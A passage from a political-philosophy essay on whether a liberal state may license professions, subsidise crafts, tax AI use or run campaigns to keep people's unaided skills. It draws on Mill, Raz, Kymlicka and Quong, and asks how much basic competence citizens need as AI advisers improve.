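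Above the minimum, Mill wanted all exams to be voluntary. He opposed letting governments exclude people from a profession because they lacked a qualification. That would rule out licences for airline pilots, and almost nobody would now accept flying without them. Mill's own principle that society may protect people from harm by others seems a good enough reason to keep such licences.

Craft subsidies divide the views more sharply. Carpenters who can hew oak by hand are useful after a cathedral fire, so a neutral state could pay a small sum to keep a few of them as insurance. The same reasoning gives little support to subsidies for lacquer or quilting. Raz could support those as well, if the crafts are worthwhile and would otherwise disappear. Kymlicka's alternative has worked at the Ise shrine, where donors have paid for the rebuilding since the Second World War, but crafts without a thousand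 years of devotion behind them may attract fewer donors.

**A tax on AI** is the hardest to defend on any view. Mill thought that taxing alcohol just to make people drink less differed only in degree from banning it, and that it was a ban for anyone who couldn't afford the higher price. He did accept that the state needs revenue and should first tax things people can easily do without, especially if they are harmful in excess. An economist might add that a worker who lets her skill fade harms colleagues who relied on her to catch mistakes, and that a tax could make her take this into account. But nobody has measured that harm. The tax would also charge the blind student and the pupil who copies an essay at the same rate, so even a perfectionist should prefer a measure that can distinguish between them.

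Mill explicitly allowed advice and persuasion, which would seem to permit a government campaign to promote mastery. For Quong, it would depend on what the campaign said. A health ministry could tell parents about the Turkish pupils who did worse in an exam after practising with a chatbot, and let them draw their own conclusions. He would object if it told adults that life without AI was better. Raz could accept that message, but even a perfectionist state would have to deliver it in a way that respected people's reason. Kennedy's fitness council had children doing sit-ups to a catchy song, which may have worked but gave them no reason to agree.

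### How high the floor goes

All this gives a liberal government fairly solid grounds for ensuring a basic level of competence. Nearly every view supports teaching children to read closely, handle numbers and judge whether someone is misleading them, and testing whether they can do these things alone. Neutral reasons give little support for promoting skill at Go or beautiful prose. The case for teaching people to write a long argument falls in between, because writing one helps a citizen think, but plenty of people who never do so still vote sensibly.

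The minimum skill that neutral reasons can justify also depends on how good machines are. If AI advisers became reliable and people could easily check which to trust, safety and citizenship might require much less unaided skill than they do now. A supporter of Raz or Ferdman would not have this reason to lower the standard, because she values exercising the ability as well as its usefulness. The dispute matters for Russell because the neutral reasons would be weakest in the world he fears, where machines can run everything.

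He could still appeal to perfectionism, or leave private advocates to promote mastery. Graham, Newport and Boyd can tell readers that thinking is worth the effort without settling the argument about neutrality, but an education minister who spent public money promoting the same view would have to justify it to people who would rather spend their time gardening.
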